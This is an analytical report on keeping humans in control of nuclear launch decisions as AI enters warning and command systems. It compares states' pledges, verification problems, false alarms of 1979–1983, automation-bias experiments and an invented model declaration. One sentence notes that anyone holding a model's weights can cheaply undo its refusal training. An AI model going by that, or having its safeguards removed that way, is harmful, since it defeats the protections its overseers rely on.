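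The nearest historical evidence concerns promises never to use nuclear weapons first. *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Narang and Michelini, 2024) examines such pledges by the Soviet Union, China and India. It concludes that adversaries believe a pledge only if relations are already fairly good or the state's forces cannot strike first, and that neither condition is common. A pledge to keep humans in the launch decision is similar, since it also concerns what a state will do in a crisis and a government could also abandon it in secret. It may be somewhat easier to believe, because a state gives up less by keeping its own officers in charge than by ruling out a first strike. Still, the comparison suggests that the small effect in the illustrative calculation is plausible.

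### The trade-off between transparency and security

Letting a rival check a weak declaration could make it more credible. Coe and Vaynman explain that states rarely agree to this because information that reassures a rival can also help it attack. An inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no forbidden weapons also learns how the base is laid out and defended.

Their model has one state that might secretly acquire weapons and another that might monitor it. If the first state stays closed to inspectors, a deal can hold only if

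δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. It depends on the chance that an attempt produces the weapon (λ), the gain if it does (G) and the cost of trying (k). The left-hand side is the value of the deal (S), which the cheating state stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered. The chance of discovery rises with τ, the probability that the other state's own intelligence detects an attempt. The factor δ discounts future gains and losses.

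Where spying alone cannot make τ high enough, the state can admit inspectors. The same kind of condition then sets a minimum level of openness, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum, beyond which the inspecting state learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its forces than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum lies below the maximum. If openness did not weaken the inspected state militarily, the two states in the model could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

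Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused to admit any. It feared they would discover how low its military stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". So a state may refuse inspection to hide weakness, not only to hide cheating.

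Well-designed inspections can sometimes reveal enough to convince a rival without revealing more than a state can safely disclose. In the talks that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them itself. Negotiators later settled on narrower inspections, such as a sensor at a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders also came to suspect that their generals were protecting bureaucratic waste and incompetence more than real secrets.

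A confidence-building measure should require less disclosure than a treaty, because the observer only has to learn enough to become less afraid, not enough to be sure of catching every violation. But the limit on what a state can safely disclose is the same, and the facts about a warning centre that would reassure a rival are often the ones that would help it attack. To show that officers really question an alert, a state would have to explain how long they take, which sensors they trust and what would make them dismiss a warning. An attacker could use those details to make a real attack look like a false alarm.

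Coe and Vaynman accept that a neutral inspector who reported only "yes" or "no" could in principle avoid the problem. But they add that both sides would have to trust the inspector to be impartial and to keep spies out, which the inspectors in Iraq reportedly could not do.

### Software and the temptation to wait

Software makes the trade-off worse. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, because warships are large and look different from civilian ships. A program that advises an officer may run on the same computer as one that replaces the officer, and an engineer can quickly swap one for the other. Their model also assumes that successful cheating becomes known at once, because the state wants to use its new weapon as leverage. A state that had secretly automated its launch decisions after promising not to would probably keep quiet,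 so its rival would depend entirely on monitoring.

In their discussion of American AI, Patell and Guest separate two claims that a rival would need to verify: that the AI systems it knows about behave as described, and that there are no others. The second is especially difficult to verify because it might require a search for secret data centres. A hidden program in a nuclear command system might need far less computing power, which could make it even harder to find. Engineers can also train a model to refuse certain requests, but anyone with access to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can undo that training at little expense, so a demonstration of the system is weak evidence of how it will behave a few months later.

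A state's intentions can also change. Most signalling models assume that a state's character is fixed, but governments and officials change, and Patell and Guest warn that a signal that would be believable from an unchanging state may therefore fail. Reassurance weakens over time, which favours regular exchanges over a single declaration. It also suggests that a state should show its rivals people and hardware where it can, because retraining launch crews or removing hand-turned keys takes longer than installing a software update.

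Opacity creates a lot of fear, but governments usually don't deal with it before they build the systems. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, a working paper revised in May 2026, Canfil (2019) argues that secrecy itself causes this delay. A state that leads in a technology hides its work so that others cannot copy it. Because others hide theirs too, the leader cannot tell how quickly they are catching up, and by the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or already in use. Early limits appeal only to an unusually far-sighted state that suspects its lead will be short. Canfil supports the argument with a formal model, data on early agreements since 1850, and the little-known cases of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems.

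Canfil's theory concerns limits on technology, which an exchange of information does not impose. An exchange might even help a leading state see sooner that its lead was shrinking. But the state would have to relax the secrecy it believes protects that lead, so the same reluctance probably applies. Perry World House, citing Canfil's 2026 article *The Opacity Trap*, mentions a related obstacle, the wish to stay flexible while a technology is new. By the time a government has settled on a plan it could describe to a rival, the contracts may be hard to undo.

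Some evidence is available without anyone's cooperation. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the more confident a state is that its forces could survive an attack and retaliate, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. A promise of human control is then easier to believe if the rival's submarines are hard to find, so the observer in the calculation starts from a figure higher than 70%. This is a prediction about incentives, though, and Horowitz acknowledges that evidence on how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems is still scarce.

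### What statements can do even if rivals doubt them

The most direct reply from defenders of declarations is that a government may lose votes at home or trust abroad if it breaks a public promise. Scholars call these losses audience costs. If the prospect of them cut the share of automated states willing to make the declaration from 80% to 50%, the declaration would raise confidence to 82% instead of 73%.

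No one knows how large such costs are. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which found that audience costs can make assurances credible, but they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained by it. Voters might care more about nuclear command, since a faulty launch system would endanger them too, but they would first have to learn that the promise had been broken. Legislators and journalists might discover this in the United States, but they are much less likely to do so in a country where the government controls the press, so the same promise may constrain one government more than another.

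A declaration also sets a standard for a state's own military, whether or not rivals believe it. If a government announces that people will make every launch decision, an officer can cite the announcement when a contractor offers a system that leaves them nothing to decide. This also helps when a government is mistaken about its own forces, a problem that signalling theory usually leaves out because it assumes a state knows the truth about itself. A government may sincerely say that humans are in charge when its officers have stopped questioning the machine, and a rival that correctly judged it to be honest would still be wrong about its command system. Horowitz warns that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is most likely when people overestimate a new technology. Internal standards that require officers to practise overruling the machine would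 address this danger, as long as someone enforced them.

Finally, statements can give rivals a common vocabulary, which can make later declarations more informative. When terms are vague, a state with an automated command system can easily issue the same declaration as a state that keeps humans in control, without quite lying. Precise terms would force it to lie outright or stay silent, and some states would presumably choose silence. For example, a government whose software picks the targets can promise a "human in the loop" more comfortably than it can promise that an officer examines every target list, has time to reject it and sometimes does.

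## What nuclear-armed states have declared about human control

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have publicly endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in some form. They did not all endorse the same thing, and because diplomats choose their wording carefully, the differences are some evidence of how far each government was willing to go.

Most of the wording below comes from the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. Several of the texts were written for meetings of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire the weapons.

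| Date | Government and form | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | United Kingdom, defence AI strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| July 2022 | France, United Kingdom and United States, joint NPT working paper | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" |
| October 2022 | United States, nuclear policy review | "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" |
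| February 2023 | United States, political declaration for other states to join | The joint wording of July 2022, as something states "should" do |
| 2024 | Blueprint for Action, from a summit in South Korea; France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed it | The same wording, as something "especially crucial" |
| November 2024 | China and United States, summit readout | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
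| December 2024 | United States, act of Congress | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" |
| October 2025 | France, United Kingdom and United States, joint statement to a UN committee | The joint wording of July 2022 |
| November 2025 | China, white paper on arms control | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" |
| February 2026 | India, speech to the Conference on Disarmament | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
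| 2026 | Russia, national NPT report | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| May 2026 | United States, national NPT report | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" |
| September 2026 | China, summit readout | AI "must be kept under human control" |

### Form and legal weight

None of these texts is a treaty, and no state could take another to court for breaking one. The only law among them is the act of Congress, which is a statement of policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle. It applies only to the American government, and a later Congress could repeal it.

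Later texts have copied the joint pledge of 2022 more than any other. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), the three Western nuclear powers presented it as long-standing policy and as something the treaty's members could endorse together. The paper does not mention AI. It also commits the three governments to procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and weigh their options in a crisis. That promise has attracted much less attention, although leaders who have no time to think have little control over the decision. Russia was unlikely to endorse the paper because it condemned the invasion of Ukraine.

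The American declaration of February 2023 was an attempt to win over more countries. It covered military AI in general, and human control of nuclear weapons was one of about a dozen recommended practices, according to DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*. The State Department left the nuclear clause out of the version it issued in November 2023, so endorsing that version did not commit a country to anything on nuclear weapons. Washington still affirmed its own commitment in May 2024, when Paul Dean, an arms control official at the department, called it "clear and strong" and asked China and Russia to match it, according to OODA Loop's *US Official Urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI* (2024).

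China responded to Dean's request six months later, when Xi Jinping met Joe Biden in Peru. A summit readout, which is a published account of what two leaders affirmed in conversation, is a light form of commitment, and Biden left office two months later. Donald Trump's administration has since made the broader pledge twice, in the joint statement of October 2025 and in its own NPT report.

Lonergan notes that a sentence in the Chinese readout of Xi's visit to Trump in September 2026 echoes the 2024 statement. But the newer sentence applies to all AI and does not mention nuclear weapons, so it adds little to what China had already said about them.

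### Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

In its national report, Russia also promises strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. The available English text is an unofficial machine translation, so individual words may be unreliable, but a "decisive" role for people seems compatible with a large role for software. In earlier comments to the United Nations, Russia called human control over weapons with AI an important constraint. It also opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. That objection is fair, but Russia's own pledge is no more precise.

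India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, made the country's statement. His phrase "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" could include orders to move or arm the weapons as well as the decision to use them. His sentence does not cover the information on which such decisions are based.

Pakistan's position is less clear. In its submission to the United Nations, it noted that some states had committed to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", said it supported the principle, and urged all "nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. In the NPT, that term covers only the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, and Pakistan is not a party to the treaty. On a strict reading, Pakistan was therefore recommending a rule to other countries. Its endorsement of the 2024 Blueprint goes further, because the Blueprint uses the broad wording of 2022 without limiting it to those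 five states.

The Arms Control Association lists no statement by Israel or North Korea, and neither appears to have made one since July. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly make a commitment about how it controls them. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces gives Kim Jong Un sole command but also provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. "Automatically" may mean that officers would carry out a plan prepared in advance or that a machine would decide, and a foreign government cannot tell which from the law.

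### How much of the chain each phrase covers

The declarations differ in how firmly they commit states to human control. In 2022 the three Western governments wrote that they "will" maintain it. Under the 2023 declaration, states "should" do so. Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to" maintain it, which is more a shared opinion about what is necessary than a promise to act. China's latest phrase, "must be kept", sounds the firmest but doesn't specify who is responsible.

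The declarations differ more in what people are supposed to control. The next table compares four formulations, read literally, with the stages between detection and launch.

| Formula | Detecting and assessing an attack | Preparing options | The decision | Sending the order and launching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The decision to use nuclear weapons" (China and United States, 2024) | No | No | Yes | Not clearly |
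| "Positive human actions in execution" (US Congress, 2024) | No | No | Assumed | Yes |
| "All actions critical to informing and executing" (France, United Kingdom and United States, 2022) | If critical | If critical | Assumed | If critical |
| Control over command, control and communications systems (UN General Assembly, 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a program merges radar and satellite data, reports 200 incoming missiles, and removes the slower responses from the list shown to the president, who then picks one of the remaining options. Both governments could use this system without breaking the 2024 formula, because a person made the decision. The 2022 formula would also require a person to control the assessment and the shortening of the list, at least if those steps count as "critical". It is hard to say what that control would require of the officers involved.

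No government has defined "critical", so each can decide which actions the promise covers. "In the loop" is not much clearer. The Pentagon's 2012 definition describes a weapon that needs a human operator to select and authorise its targets, which fits a missile battery but not software that summarises intelligence. The 2022 formula covers the steps that inform a decision and the steps that execute it but does not mention the decision itself, presumably because the three governments took it for granted that a person would make it.

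The American wording has shifted slightly too. In October 2022 the United States promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In the report of May 2026, it dropped that phrase and promised a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing those decisions. The change could mean that one person at each stage is now enough, whereas the older text required one for every critical action, or an official may just have been tidying the sentence. The joint statement of October 2025, which the United States supported, had kept the older phrase.

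### Whether the pledges cost anything

Kahn (2022), in *Mending the "Broken Arrow"*, accepts that no government wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Human confirmation of a launch has been standard practice for decades, and putting it in writing would require no concession to an adversary. Kahn counts this in favour of a joint declaration, because rivals could agree on it even during the war in Ukraine. But because signing requires no concession, it is not credible evidence that a state will keep the pledge.

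The objection is strong against the narrow formula but weaker against the broad one. A state that took "all actions critical to informing" seriously would have to slow down or give up some of the software that its generals want for warning and planning, but outsiders can't see whether it has done so. Kahn mentions a more concrete commitment. The US Air Force has indicated that its B-21 bomber, which can fly without a crew, will carry nuclear weapons only when a person is flying it. This commitment gives up an option the aircraft was designed to offer, and it is much clearer what would count as breaking it.

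Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, make a more serious criticism, that the pledges may create an "illusion of safety". A person in the loop can still make a terrible decision by trusting the software too much or distrusting it when it is right. They propose that states instead agree on a limit for the risk, such as less than a 1 in 10 million chance of accidental launch per year. Analysts would estimate the risk as they do for nuclear power stations, by tracing a fault through each safeguard and multiplying the chances that the safeguards fail.

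Some invented figures show how this differs from a pledge. Suppose that software reports a nonexistent attack once every ten years. Backup systems miss the error one time in 100, officers miss what the backups missed one time in 100, and leaders who receive the false warning launch one time in 100. The yearly risk is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

or 1 in 10 million. If the officers grow used to the software and start to miss one error in ten, the risk becomes ten times as high. People still occupy all the same posts, and the government has kept its promise.

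The risk would be very hard to quantify. Saltini and Pan concede that states may be unable to do so with confidence, but think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a bare promise of human control guarantees. The official texts cannot settle the matter. They are good evidence of what a government is willing to be held to publicly and the limits of that commitment, but offer very little evidence of what its software does or how its officers use it.

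### Whether the pledges created a norm

Defenders of the pledges reply that even a promise that is easy to make can become a standard that other governments feel obliged to meet. The order of events gives this some support. Three states made the pledge in 2022, the United States asked China and Russia to follow in 2024, China did so that November, and Russia and India issued statements in 2026. Pakistan explicitly cited other states' commitments. This does not prove that the earlier pledges caused the later ones, since each government also had its own reasons to look responsible. But the repeated borrowing of phrases shows that diplomats were at least working from one another's texts.

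The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* quotes both the American-Chinese formula and the broader Western one in its preamble. It demands human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, which is more than any nuclear-armed state had promised. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put human control into practice and, where security allows, to tell other states how they implement them. Such resolutions are not legally binding, even when they use the word "demands".

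The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the text by 115 votes to 8 on 31 October 2025, with the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voting against and China, India and Pakistan abstaining, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). The United States, Britain and France complained in their *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The United States had already rejected global governance of AI in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025).

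The three governments reaffirmed their pledge while voting against a resolution that quoted it. The resolution asked for more than they had offered, so the two positions do not quite contradict each other, but they do suggest that support for the norm is firm only when it is narrowly defined. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) describes the resolution more hopefully, as a platform for continuing talks on human oversight, and the Assembly did put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session. In July 2026, however, the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the nuclear powers on how to implement or enforce the principle.

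## Which command functions could be declared human-only: false alarms and experiments with operators

A government could make its promise of human control more precise by naming the steps in warning and command that only people will perform. It would have to choose them carefully, because software already performs some steps faster than people could. Past false alarms, in which officers had to decide whether a machine's warning was real, are the best evidence of where a person is needed. Experiments on how people use a computer's advice give some idea of whether officers would still recognize a false alarm if AI produced the warning.

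### What people did in three false alarms

In the early hours of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* explains that a technician had loaded a training tape, and the computer sent its contents to the main US warning centres as if they were real. Eight minutes after the missiles appeared, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, and further checks exposed the mistake (UPI, 2019). Investigators could not reproduce the fault.

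People caught this error, but only after NORAD had accepted it. Reports of the incident alarmed the Soviet leadership, which complained to Washington.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives a much fuller account of the alarm of 3 June 1980. At about 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC officers called NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch, but the SAC duty controller still sent bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's command centre received a separate report of submarine-launched missiles.

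Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had concluded that the data were false, because the satellites and radars had detected no missiles, the numbers on the screens did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the displays differed between command posts. A single faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment had been randomly replacing zeros with twos in the part of the message that gave the number of missiles. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

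The fault recurred three days later while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and some bomber crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that this alarm ended before it reached a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. In later interviews, Petrov said the decision took about five minutes and he was far from certain. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile engines.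 Much of this account depends on Petrov's memory.

In 1980 and 1983, the officers could compare the alarm with information that had reached them by another route. AI that fuses all the sensor data into one picture could make this comparison impossible. If the fusion program were at fault, every command post might show the same plausible attack, and two of the three reasons officers had to doubt the 1980 alarm would no longer apply. The third would apply only if officers could still see what each sensor had detected.

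Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that more false alerts were possible but "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Three alarms are too few to show how reliable those safeguards are, and scepticism about warnings could be disastrous in a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers who did so well in June 1980 could have recognised a real attack that followed a burst of false data.

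### Experiments with operators

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its partly hidden shape. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI program or a human analyst, how much testing or training it had supposedly had, and whether its advice was right.

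When an AI program gave the advice, the estimated chance that a person would change an answer was 20% for those with the least background in AI, a peak of 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. This suggests that a moderate background in AI makes people more willing to defer to a machine. But the measure counts changes after both good and bad advice, so a high figure alone does not show that people trusted the AI too much.

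Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, where participants had enough visual information to check the AI's answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the study's statistical model estimates the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

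Cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, at 44.4% and 45.1%. Those two figures probably exaggerate distrust of AI. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and they seem to have included people who were right from the start and had nothing to change. (The cadets should have had about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516.)

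Neither group consisted of trained warning crews, who might do better. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four studies without such evidence gave experts tasks that matched their own work. Three of the other nine also did this and found much weaker bias. In the remaining studies, many participants were paid online workers with no stake in the answer.

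But real attacks almost never happen, which is a problem for warning crews that the aircraft experiments did not reproduce. Hart and Goldwater report that between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America, or about two a week. None was an attack, and officers presumably learned to be sceptical. If AI filtered out nine in ten of these detections, only about ten a year would remain, and officers might believe those more readily. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. As warning software becomes more accurate, its remaining mistakes could therefore become more dangerous.

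The experiments also did not test whether people miss a threat when the machine fails to report it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. It warns that if people defer too much, a human in the loop becomes in practice a human on the loop. The cadets' results show that people with military training can resist bad advice in a simple task. Armed forces would need to run and publish the proposed tests to show how often a warning crew would do the same.

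### The functions compared

The table lists the command functions in order, from warning to the end of an attack. The column on automation describes the United States and draws mainly on Saltini and colleagues. The last two columns are judgements based on how each function works.

| Function | What a human-only pledge would mean | Existing automation | Cost in speed or survivability | Could an outsider notice a breach? |
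|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the attack | People work out how many missiles are coming and where they will land | Software merges sensor data and calculates paths, impact points and arrival times | Prohibitive; the missiles might land first | No |
| Judging whether the warning is valid | An officer examines the evidence and declares the warning real or false | Software raises the alert and checks it against intelligence databases | A few minutes, which the United States already accepts | Only through leaks or observed exercises |
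| Recommending options | Officers choose the options that the leader sees | Software presents options and their consequences | Little for plans written in advance; perhaps hours for new ones | No |
| Deciding to launch | An authorised leader decides | None that the government acknowledges | None unless an attack kills or cuts off everyone with authority | Not reliably |
| Authenticating and sending the order | People confirm who gave the order, release the message and launch | Software composes the coded message | Seconds or minutes; far more if people must also choose its route | Partly; visitors could see crews and launch keys |
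| Changing targets | An officer approves every new target | Software calculates flight paths and helps plan launches | Little against silos; a mobile launcher might move away | No |
| Ending an attack | People decide to stop and send the order | Probably the same message software | A short delay, during which more weapons might be launched | The result, but not who or what ordered it |

A pledge should separate assessing an attack from judging whether the warning is valid, because the two are easy to confuse. A state can leave the first task to machines, since no officer could calculate the paths of hundreds of missiles in time, and still require a person to do the second. The officers in 1980 were useful because they asked whether the software's output made sense.

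The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a February 2025 workshop where 30 specialists in nuclear and AI policy rated AI as riskier in planning, targeting and decision support than in early warning. That is a little surprising, since all three false alarms above began in early warning. But the rating applied to older, rule-based software, and the participants grew more worried when they considered generative AI. They were less worried about results that people had time to check, which is a reason to treat a menu of options produced in peacetime differently from one produced during an attack.

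A government gives up almost nothing by keeping the launch decision human while its leaders are alive and able to communicate. But an attack might kill them and leave no one able to order retaliation, which is the usual argument for having machines trigger it. A state can reduce this risk by naming successors or letting commanders act in defined circumstances. These commanders would still be human decision-makers, although rivals may not find this reassuring.

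A promise that humans will approve every change of target would be especially hard to check. The United States and Russia agreed in 1994 to stop aiming their missiles at each other, but neither could confirm that the other had done so, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. Outsiders would see even less evidence of whether a human had approved each change.

Pledges seldom cover how an attack ends. Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that American doctrine treats stopping an attack, and destroying or disabling weapons, as part of directing the forces. Requiring a person to make every decision to stop might be a mistake, since a machine that blocks orders with the wrong codes makes an unauthorised launch less likely. But an enemy who could trick the machine could block a genuine order. A sensible compromise would let software hold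 back orders that fail authentication but leave the decision to end an attack to people.

### Conditions beyond a human in the loop

Saltini and Pan object that a person in the loop can still approve a false warning, a problem that naming human-only functions would not by itself solve. They propose instead a limit on the risk of accidental launch, following the approach of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission illustrates its approach with a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, which leaves the designer to choose between a ripcord and an automatic device. By 1986 it had applied this approach to reactors, setting a goal of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation.

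A human-only pledge specifies one part of a command system, the human operator, but not how often the whole system may fail. In a risk estimate of the kind Saltini and Pan propose, the risk from threat data invented by an AI system would roughly halve if operators followed bad advice as often as the cadets did rather than as often as the public did.

The human part of the calculation is the hardest to measure. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that their techniques account poorly for human and organisational failings, and that reactor regulators have kept some fixed rules and layers of backup for this reason. A state could therefore combine the two approaches by keeping certain functions human and adding conditions that give the people in those posts a better chance of catching an error.

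**Labelled outputs.** Shanahan wants American leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. Otherwise, leaders might not know that AI had shaped what they were reading, particularly if its output reached them in an ordinary intelligence report. Labels should also include how thoroughly engineers have tested the system. This information can affect behaviour: cadets in the West Point experiment changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed that the adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested. It would have to be accurate to avoid encouraging misplaced trust.

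**Independent sensors.** Under an American rule, two independent sensor systems must agree before an alert. The rule could not have prevented the false alarm of June 1980, because the faulty chip was in the equipment that passed on NORAD's analysis. Afterwards, the Air Force told SAC's duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. The sensor readings therefore need to stay separate until they reach the officer's screen.

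**Minimum decision time** is the hardest condition to guarantee, because the attacker partly determines the time available. In another false alarm, the Pentagon told Colonel William Odom, an aide to the president's national security adviser, that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon. Odom wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. A government could promise ten minutes of deliberation only if it were prepared to let the first missiles land. A state with well-hidden submarines could make that promise more easily than one that depends on silos.

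**The power to reject advice.** Gryazin's principles would give officers the authority and time to overrule the machine. Officers also need some assurance that doing so will not end their careers, and practice with false warnings that look convincing. Being able to reject advice does not guarantee better decisions. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

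### The objection to broad pledges

A government might try to address all these problems by promising that people will control everything that informs a nuclear decision. Read strictly, this promise would forbid a good deal of useful automation, including safeguards worth keeping. Many of NORAD's fixes after June 1980 were automatic. Engineers added programs to trace each message through the system, codes to detect transmission errors, and an alarm that sounds whenever an attack message goes out. Agahi suggests that AI could also recognise unusual readings from a broken sensor.

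A government would probably keep them and quietly decide that its promise did not cover them. Its rivals would then not know what else it had excluded. The participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no American method for assessing proposals to add AI, so officials would have little to guide them in deciding what the promise covered.

The objection is convincing against a pledge that covers every kind of work equally, but it does not justify limiting the pledge to the launch decision. That would leave out the human judgement that the alarms of 1980 and 1983 were false. A state can avoid both problems by specifying both what software may do and what it may not do.

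### An illustrative declaration

The following text is an invented example, and no government has proposed it:

1. Software may detect launches, combine sensor data and calculate where missiles will land.
2. Only an officer may declare a warning valid, after seeing separate readings from at least two independent kinds of sensor.
3. Every assessment or option that AI has helped to prepare will carry a label, and officers may reject it.
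4. Only people whom our law authorises may decide to use nuclear weapons or to end their use. People will release and carry out their orders.
5. Software may not change a weapon's target until an officer approves the change.
6. Each year our crews will practise rejecting false warnings, and we will invite foreign officers to observe.

Of the seven functions in the table, the text lets software assess an attack and requires a person for the other six, although AI may help prepare the options. Software could still route orders without restriction and block any with the wrong codes, so the text would keep the automation most likely to matter in a damaged network. Points 2 and 4 should add little delay for the United States, which already works in much this way. Point 5 could seriously hamper a state that plans to strike mobile launchers.

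Point 2 would have helped in 1980, when the separate readings showed nothing. Its value in 1983 is less certain, because ground radars cannot see distant missiles until several minutes after launch. Waiting for the radars would have been right that time, but in a real attack the Soviet Union might have lost some of its silos during the delay. A state that found this unacceptable could weaken point 2 to allow reliance on a single sensor in an emergency, but the exception would then apply in the very situation that worries its rivals.

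The text also leaves gaps. Point 4 permits a government to authorise junior commanders in advance. The text sets no minimum time for the decision, because few governments could honour one, so an officer with thirty seconds could satisfy point 2 without really judging anything. Foreign observers could time the officers in the exercise under point 6, but the crews would know that it was an exercise and that they were being watched.

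## The record of missile launch notifications

A launch notification gives advance notice of a missile test or space launch, so that people watching the warning sensors do not mistake the launch for an attack. A rival can easily check such a notice, unlike a promise about a command post. The main agreement on these notices has outlasted every treaty between Washington and Moscow limiting their long-range nuclear weapons.

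### How a notice works under the 1988 agreement

Earlier agreements covered only some launches. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to announce missiles that would fly beyond their own territory towards the other country. Their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea also required them to warn ships and aircraft away from danger areas, but the warning did not have to mention a missile. In 1982 President Reagan proposed that each side announce every test of a long-range missile, and negotiators wrote this into the draft of START, a treaty to reduce strategic weapons. In May 1988, with START still unfinished, the United States suggested a separate agreement, and the two countries signed it on 31 May. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* gives the text and an official history.

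Under the agreement, either government must give at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the coordinates of the area where the payload will come down. It is valid for four days, and the sender does not have to report a cancellation or a postponement within those four days. For a launch from a submarine, the notice gives only a sea or a quarter of an ocean as the launch area, which protects the submarine's position. The sender chooses the size of the impact area. The agreement has no expiry date, and either government can leave on 12 months' notice.

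The two governments send the notices through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which they agreed to create in 1987. In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a study of launch notifications, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to a group in the US Congress that wanted "crisis control centres" for emergencies as well as routine messages. Translators and experts staff the centres, which now also handle notices under most of the two countries' other arms agreements.

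### The later agreements

Other governments have copied the basic design but changed the range of missiles, the deadline and the channel.

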